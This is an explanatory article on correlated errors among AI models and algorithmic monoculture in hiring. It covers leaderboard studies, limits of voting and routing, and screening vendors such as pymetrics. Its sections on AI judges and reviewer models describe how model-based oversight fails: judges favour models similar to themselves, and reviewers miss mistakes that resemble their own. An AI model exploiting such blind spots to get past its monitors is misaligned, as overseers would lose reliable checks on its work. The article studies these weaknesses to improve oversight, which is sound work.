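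When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Most of the questions have three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict.

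Some of the closest pairs were predictable. When two Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because one was built on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and a customer who bought both to get a second opinion would almost never have seen a different answer.

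High agreement between models' wrong answers doesn't show that they learned their mistakes from a common source. Some wrong options are more plausible than others and may attract any model, just as they attract students. Faulty answer keys also raise agreement, because two models that both give the true answer are marked wrong. The statistic also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether something is fraud, two models that are both wrong always agree, even if their errors are independent.

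### Company, design and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the others stay the same. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. The last row is the sum of three of their coefficients, for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than about five models in six, if accuracy follows a bell curve).

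| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both clearly more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Shared origins and high accuracy both go with more agreement between models, but their relative importance differs between the two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture adds about 14 points, nearly three times as much as high accuracy. On HELM, high accuracy adds six times as much as a shared company. The HELM regression could not include architecture because HELM has more commercial models, whose makers often keep their architectures secret.

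People choosing a pair of models usually want accurate ones, but accurate models tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be converging. Another possibility is that good models already get the straightforward questions right, and the questions they still miss include a larger share with trick options or wrong answer keys.

### Models that grade other models

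Companies often have one model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Correlated errors distort the grades. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge would answer 800 correctly. Both are right on 650 questions and both are wrong on 150. If the judge accepts any answer that matches its own, the model's score depends on how often the two agree on those 150:

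- At one third, the score is 650 + 50 = 700, which happens to be correct.
- At 60%, it is 650 + 90 = 740.
- At 90%, it is 650 + 135 = 785.

The judge also rejects 50 correct answers, all to questions it would have got wrong itself. This lowers the strongest models' scores most. When Kim and colleagues used each company's best model as a judge in this way, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

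A real judge can decide whether an answer is right without comparing it with its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges still favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that didn't just reflect accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right.

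Their measure is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares the observed agreement *o* with the agreement *e* expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a negative score means that they agree less. To find *o*, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average the totals over all questions. Two models that are 49% and 51% sure of the same option therefore count as nearly alike, although one would choose it and the other wouldn't. The expected agreement is

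*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)*w*,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and *w* is the chance that two random wrong answers match. If two models are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and each puts all its confidence in one answer, *e* is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Like the chance level in the leaderboard study, *e* treats all wrong options as equally tempting, so one attractive wrong answer can raise the score of two unrelated models.

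Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher grades to the models most similar to it. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models tend to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between grade and similarity was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen2.5 model's 41%.

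All nine judges date from 2024, and the bias tended to be weaker in the larger ones, so current judges may be fairer. But a company may not avoid the problem by picking a judge from a different maker, because the bias depended on how similar the judge and the model were, not only on whether they shared a maker. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model on questions whose answers are known.

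Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more on tasks where the two were less alike.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose a company asks several models to estimate a quantity and takes the average. If each estimate has variance σ² and every two estimates have correlation *r*, the average of *n* of them has variance

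σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* independent estimates, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7 independent models. Each added model helps less than the one before, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 in this case.

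| Correlation | 5 models | 30 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this formula to Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 fairly small models. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 such answers counted as 1.1 independent answers. The correlation fell to 0.59 when the answers came from different models, but 30 of them still counted as only 1.65 independent answers.

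Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies didn't influence one another, and once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were uncorrelated. Averaging could not remove that average error, because every copy shared it. Letting the agents debate brought their answers much closer together but barely changed the shared error.

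All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this accounted for only a small part of the error they shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič say the rest could come from similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key. They flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes, and removing those made little difference.

### When every model is wrong

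The effective number is exact for averages, but a vote on right and wrong answers depends on more than the correlation between each pair of models. Suppose three models each answer four yes-or-no questions. The table shows which models are wrong on each question in two cases.

| Question | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models 1, 2 and 3 | Models 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Model 1 | Models 1 and 3 |
| 3 | Model 2 | Models 2 and 3 |
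| 4 | Model 3 | None |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. In case A, all three models fail on question 1, so nobody could get it right by choosing among their answers. In case B, at least one model is right on every question. Yet majority voting gets three questions right in case A and only one in case B.

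Chen (2026) builds on this difference in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, a method that chooses one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of them. This limit applies to votes, to routers, which pick one model for each question, and to cascades, which ask a cheap model first and an expensive one if the cheap one seems unsure. Only a system that writes a new answer could do better.

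Chen measured β with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model got 83.6%, so any such method could gain at most 11.2 points over it.

To see whether pairwise correlations would have predicted this, Chen used a standard statistical model of joint errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, write its simplest form as

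*Z* = √*r* · *U* + √(1 − *r*) · ξ.

Here *U* is a component that all the models share on a question, ξ is a random component specific to each model, and both follow a bell curve. A model errs when its *Z* falls below a threshold. With the correlation measured from Chen's data, this predicts that all 67 models will fail together on 2.1% of the problems. A version with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicts 2.3%.

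Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on the same few problems. If these make up 5% of problems, and each model independently gets 20% of the others wrong, then three models all fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ = 5.8% of problems, and ten models on 5.0%. By contrast, the bell-curve model's rate eventually falls towards zero as more models are added. The gap in Chen's data grew as expected, from almost nothing for two models to an observed rate about two and a half times the predicted one for 67.

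This is a single-author preprint from a company, KAIKAKU, and its main result rests on 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong kind of correlation and found a 32-fold gap, which Chen now calls spurious. Any error in the reference solutions or automatic grading would also look like a failure of every model, though about ten of the 17 problems would have to be faulty to bring the observed rate down to the predicted rate.

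Chen found the same pattern in a harder set of mathematics problems, where all the models failed on 13 of 298, and in programming, where all 18 models failed on 5 of 63. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, however, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10. When dozens of models choose among a few options, one will often pick the right answer by luck, which raises the ceiling, but nobody can tell which model was lucky. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models' abilities look more varied than they would be at work.

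The mathematical point is much more certain than the measurement. It also suggests a cheap test for anyone thinking of paying for several models. They can give every model the same few hundred questions from the intended job and count the ones that all of them get wrong.

### Why a different maker may not help much

Models from one maker seem to be only slightly more correlated in their errors than models from different makers, which suggests that shared training is not the main cause of joint errors. Chen tested 15 models from nine makers. On a mixture of easier tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within and 0.38 across. By the formula for effective voters, five models from one family would count as 1.6 independent voters on the easier tests, and five from different families as 1.8. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no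 clear difference between models of the same family and others.

Models with nothing in common can still fail together if some tasks are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this for a model that writes software and a second one that reviews it. Let *b* be the writer's chance of making a certain kind of mistake on a given task, and *t* the reviewer's chance of missing it. The average chance that a mistake gets past both is

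average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The writer makes a mistake on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, for an average of 10%. The reviewer misses 10% of mistakes on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, for an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages would put the share of tasks that end with an undetected mistake at 3%. The true share is half of 2% × 10% plus half of 18% × 50%, which is 4.6%. The extra 1.6 points are the covariance between the two models' error rates, which appears even though neither model affects the other and they need not share any training.

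Shared training can increase the covariance, because a mistake that looks normal to the writer may also look normal to a reviewer trained on the same code. Ghanem points out that using a reviewer from a different supplier doesn't remove this cause, since suppliers train on much of the same public text. Tracing copied files can show why two inference servers have the same flaw, but wrong answers can't be traced in a comparable way, so the two causes are hard to separate. To test a given pair directly, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's own mistakes with how often it misses planted mistakes from other sources.

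### A vote on Colombian law

The classical argument for majority voting assumes that voters err independently. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a version in which each voter is right more than half the time, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as voters are added. Aksu also shows that if a shared cause of error can push voters' accuracy below 50% on some questions, some chance of a wrong majority remains no matter how many voters are added.

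In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while the majority vote was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models averaged about 75%, and if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

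The vote did worse than the best model partly because of correlated errors, but also because the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, had votes that counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still did nearly ten points better than the average model, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Some of the shared errors also came from the test, because several of the hardest questions were about documents the models hadn't received or court rulings made after their training.

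Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the models grouped by ability rather than by maker. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence against a family effect than it seems, because they also counted agreement on right answers. Two models that are each right nearly 90% of the time must agree on most questions, which CAPA corrects for.

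Chen's results suggest that how accurate the individual models are matters a lot. Across every possible group of three from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority answer was on average less accurate than the best member's, by 10 points on the harder test and 2 on the easier ones. But when the models were similarly accurate, three different ones beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that mixing five comparable models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but none of their mixtures clearly beat a team of copies of the best model.

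A router could in principle avoid the weakness of voting by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. Chen tried four routers, and none captured much of the possible gain. One was GPT-5-mini, which received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the model that was best overall.

### Three programs and a million tests

Voting did much better in software. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification. In the original experiment, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, so joint failure is not unique to AI.

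For the new version, coding agents with 23 different models wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed an initial test, and Ron and colleagues ran each of these on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and using another company's model doesn't remove the ambiguity.

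Even so, voting removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131. The benefit was uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average for a single program.

If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. A vote can be well worth having even when it prevents far fewer failures than independence would predict. It also helped that these programs rarely failed, whereas the models in the legal test were wrong about a quarter of the time. On most inputs where one program was wrong, the other two could outvote it.

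Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models in five programming languages. According to Ghanem, a vote among five of these models' programs achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the choice of models mattered far more than the language or the prompt. Ghanem also suggests checks that don't use a language model. For example, a tool that checks a program for memory errors doesn't repeat patterns learned from public code, but it catches only the kinds of mistake it was built to find.

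Another way to improve a vote is to change the number of votes needed for approval. A bank that loses more by accepting a bad payment than by rejecting a good one might require four votes out of five. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best threshold depends on how errors coincide as well as on these costs. Its statistical model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models, gave suitable thresholds for cases not used in the fitting.

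### Giving each family one vote

If models from one family repeat each other's errors, an ordinary vote gives the largest family too much influence. Suppose five of seven voters belong to one family and all make the same mistake, while the other two, each from a separate family, are right. The wrong answer wins an ordinary vote 5 to 2. If each family first settles on one answer and the families then vote, the right answer wins 2 to 1.

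In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families but counted as only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the test, the majority was wrong although the best model was right. Voting by family raised accuracy on these questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

Bugaud measured that gain on questions where the ordinary vote always fails, so a different rule could not do worse there. Even a gain of 26 points on 6.5% of the questions would add only about 1.7 points overall, and the rule will lose some other questions where the large family is right and two small ones are wrong. A more elaborate method that learned how much weight to give family diversity and each model's quality raised overall accuracy by 0.6% to 2.5%.

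These results and those from the Hugging Face leaderboard show a family effect, while Fortuna and Bertalanič found none and Chen found a small one. The studies may define "family" differently. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted from the same few base models, whereas a large company's successive models may differ considerably from each other. If so, an operator would do better to check whether two models share a base model than whether they come from the same company.

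### What a joint failure costs

Errors that coincide don't raise the average number of failures, but they concentrate them on fewer days. Suppose a company runs 256 agents, each of which fails on 1% of days and costs $1,000 when it does. The average loss is $2,560 a day, whether or not the failures coincide. If the agents fail independently, about seven or eight typically fail on the worst 1% of days. If they all depend on one model and fail only when it does, the company loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $256,000 on the other.

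In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that if all the agents in a fleet share a model, the average loss on the worst days can't fall below a certain share of the whole, however many agents the fleet has. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this minimum. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real deployments as an open problem.

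A second model would help the company with 256 agents, but how much depends on whether the two models fail on the same days. Suppose half the agents move to another model that also fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all 256 agents will stop on one day in 10,000. If half of each model's failures coincide with the other's, all the agents will stop on one day in 200, only half as often as with a single model.

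## Employers that screen applicants with the same model

When a company runs 256 agents on one model and they all fail, the company bears the consequences of its own choice. But when employers screen job applicants with the same model, much of the harm from its mistakes falls on the applicants, who had no part in choosing it. An applicant whom the model underrates at one employer may be screened by it again at the next. In May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used screening algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

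### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Employers can lose too, even if the shared algorithm is better than their own recruiters. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each have one vacancy and choose from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the top remaining candidate on its list. The recruiters make their mistakes independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

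Suppose there are three candidates, Ana, Ben and Carl, whose work would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The only mistake anyone makes is to rank Ana last, in the order Ben, Carl, Ana. A recruiter does this 30% of the time and the algorithm 10%. A firm hiring alone would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 with the algorithm and 8.5 with its recruiter.

If both firms use the algorithm, 10% of the time they both overlook Ana and hire Ben and Carl. If both use recruiters, one firm will hire Ana unless both recruiters overlook her, which happens 30% × 30% = 9% of the time. The expected total is 0.90 × 15 + 0.10 × 5 = 14.0 with the algorithm and 0.91 × 15 + 0.09 × 5 = 14.1 with recruiters.

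The firms will still choose the algorithm, as the expected value of one firm's hire shows.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 7.05 | 6.85 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.85 | 7.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and each gets 7.00 instead of the 7.05 it would get if neither did. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. The total would be highest, at 14.7, if only one firm used the algorithm, but the other would then gain by switching to it.

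The loss is also small in some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one with two firms and three candidates, it is about 4%. In another with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. But they show that the total can fall from positive to negative if some hires cost more than they produce.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved a limit on the loss. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking method is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Firms that each follow their own interest then get at least half the value they could get from the best choice of methods. This guarantee holds for any number of firms but weakens if the methods are systematically biased.

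Whether sharing a ranking does harm depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the usual mistake is to rank the candidates Carl, Ana, Ben. If both firms use the same ranking and it contains this mistake, the first hires Carl and the second hires Ana, so only one firm suffers. If each firm has its own recruiter, either recruiter could make the mistake. If each ranking has a 10% chance of containing it, the firms hire Ana and Ben 90% of the time with a shared ranking, but only 81% of the time with two independent ones.

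Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't cover this case. It assumes, among other things, that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. They found that some standard models of error don't meet this condition, and that under one of them it makes no difference whether employers share a ranking.

### Counting the people everyone rejects

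To measure the effect on applicants, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a ratio in their 2022 paper. It divides the share of people whom every employer rejects by the share expected if the employers decided independently:

*H* = share rejected by all / (rejection rate 1 × rejection rate 2 × …).

If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, all three should reject the same 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If all three actually reject the same 5%, *H* is the actual overlap divided by the expected overlap, or 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. The highest possible value is 25, when all three reject the same 20%. If each rejected half the applicants, the highest value would be only 50 / 12.5 = 4, so *H* is hard to compare between markets with very different rejection rates.

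The paper used this measure to test the component-sharing hypothesis, counting a wrong prediction as a rejection. It trained several models on records such as US census responses. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although their average accuracy hardly changed. The abstract calls this effect reliable, but in some of the detailed results, sharing made no difference or had the opposite effect.

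The results for shared base models were mixed. In one test, models had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, failed together less often than models trained from scratch on those photographs. The paper suggests that CLIP's much broader training may have kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

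The amount of overlap also depended on how developers adapted the base model. For both images and text, leaving the base model unchanged and training only a small final layer produced more overlap than retraining all of it. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of a text model's parameters produced about as little overlap as full retraining. Knowing that two vendors started from the same base model therefore isn't enough to predict whether they will reject the same people.

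A follow-up study examined nine commercial models for text, images and speech, none of which screened job applicants. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that in every setting the models all failed or all succeeded together more often than expected. When one model improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom the other models already handled correctly.

### Twenty firms and sixty résumés

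Kim and colleagues had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against each of 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. The table shows figures for 20 firms in their five settings.

| How firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| All use the same model | 75% |
| Each uses a model from the same company | Somewhat more than with random models |
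| Each uses one of the companies' latest models | Somewhat more than with random models |
| Each picks any of the 20 models at random | About 20% |
| Each ranks applicants at random, without a model | 0.3% |

The first and last figures follow from the rule for interviews. Firms with the same model all interview the same quarter of applicants, so the other 75% get no interviews however many firms there are. If the firms choose independently, the probability that an applicant gets no interview from any of the 20 firms is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

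Using a variety of models therefore removed most of the exclusion in this simulation, but left it about 60 times as high as it would be if employers chose independently. Some of the remaining exclusion may be deserved. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some is acceptable, since an accountant who applies for 20 identical nursing jobs should get no interviews. They also didn't simulate 20 human recruiters, who would surely agree about some applicants too.

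People also rated 450 of the pairs. For models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. This suggests that the models share mistakes, but the correlation probably overstates how much, because errors in the human ratings raise it, just as errors in an answer key do.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

If the top quarter of applicants take other jobs, a firm with a vacancy moves down its list. Peng and Garg (2023) argue in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that when firms do this, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

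In their model, a shared score also makes applicants better off on average. Someone with a high shared score gets an offer from every firm and can take their favorite. With separate evaluations, an applicant might get a single offer, from their fourteenth choice. Everyone hired under the shared score gets their first choice, partly because the model spreads applicants' preferences evenly across firms. Applicants were also better off on average under the shared score in simulations where many of them preferred the same firms.

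Some strong applicants lose out because the shared algorithm underrates them. In one of Peng and Garg's examples, applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, there are jobs for half of them, and the error in each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between -0.5 and 0.5. If all employers use the same score, applicants need at least 0.5 to get a job. An applicant with a true value of 0.7 then has a 70% chance of getting one, and an applicant with a true value of 0.3 has a 30% chance.

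If 25 firms score everyone separately, each applicant has 25 chances of a lucky score, so the firms can raise the bar to about 0.96 and still fill their jobs. The stronger applicant then has a 99.9% chance of at least one offer, and the weaker one has no chance. With a shared score, the stronger applicant has a 70% chance of their favourite job and a 30% chance of no job at all. Whether they are better off with the shared score depends on how badly they need the work. Firms do worse with it, because they hire more of the weaker applicants.

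Separate evaluations also reward people who can apply widely, since each application is another chance. Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. When firms ranked applicants at random, submitting 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired. When every firm used the same model, it made the applicant only twice as likely to be hired. The simulation also confirmed that a single model gives applicants the firms they prefer, but Peng and Garg worked on this study too, so it was not an independent test.

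The simulation's results for firms were less favourable to variety. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. But they did best when each used one of the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection but also had more correlated errors.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 paper, extend the defence to concerns about discrimination in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If every available algorithm ranks all members of some group or other last, a single shared one will put that whole group at the bottom, while a mixture may leave some of its members with jobs. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, but a mixture still could by chance. They therefore don't think sharing clearly makes group exclusion more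 likely, and they suggest that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many.

They take the loss of information more seriously. Several algorithms together provide more information about the candidates than one of them does. They suggest combining the algorithms into one that every firm uses, which could do at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether it is practical.

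However, the number of hires may fall when firms rank applicants the same way, because they can waste their interviews on the same few people and leave jobs unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) suggests that a shared hiring platform could prevent this by showing firms how many others are competing for each applicant, but that it would probably be of limited use without that information.

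Counting the unemployed at a single moment also leaves out how long each person stays unemployed. If firms evaluate applicants separately, someone who was unlucky this month may do better next month, but if firms share a score, a low score can keep the same person out of work for as long as that score lasts.

### Evidence from four million applications

One vendor, pymetrics, has applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. Their results lasted 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, and presented their findings at the FAccT conference in June 2026.

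Employers seldom used the same model. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. But 42 of the 555 models served more than one employer, and all the models used results from the same 12 games. The researchers treat a negative recommendation as a rejection because each job attracted about 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could read.

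On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If the decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four jobs would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten jobs, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with an expected 0.02% or so. These expected figures are rough because rejection rates vary between jobs, but the researchers' own baseline, which uses each job's rate, was also significantly below the observed rate for every number of applications.

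The researchers compared this with an earlier study in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what it would be if the companies had decided independently. The researchers conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening.

The comparison can't establish this, because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even completely separate employers would tend to reject some of the same people. The researchers acknowledge that the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of applicants' ability. Their study shows that rejections by employers using the same vendor coincide much more than chance would predict, but it doesn't show how much of the overlap is unfair or would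 disappear if the employers used different vendors.

The researchers could also find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which is impossible with human recruiters. They had 495 pymetrics models evaluate 939 applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But people don't apply to 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each applicant to models that had also assessed people with similar applications, each applicant needed 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

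### Rules and proposals

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026) points out that such an audit compares demographic groups without considering how many employers use the tool. A tool could therefore pass at every company and still reject the same people everywhere. The post also cites a state audit from December 2025 that found weak enforcement. In a survey of 32 companies, the city had identified one compliance problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

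Sharing a tool can also make bias harder to detect. The city's guidance describes a vendor pooling data from several employers for its audit. In the pooled pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of the jobs with enough data. They recommend that auditors check each job.

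The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, which places duties on both vendors and employers. The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Bommasani and colleagues propose that government agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor, partly because an outage at a company like HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers. They also want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access to vendors' data, as EU law does for large online platforms. Without such a right, studies like theirs depend on a vendor's willingness to cooperate, and their unflattering results may discourage other vendors from cooperating.

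Hedden and Raghavan quote a stricter proposal from 2022 that would make it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate hiring in a whole sector. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, replacing a single model with a random mixture reduced the share of applicants without an interview from 75% to about 20%, so a ban might give many more people an interview. But the ban would not make the remaining models independent, and it would not put more people in work if the number of jobs stayed the same.

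The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening, according to Hedden and Raghavan. An applicant that a shared model underrates would then have a new chance at each firm, but the firms would sometimes interview a weaker applicant instead of a stronger one.
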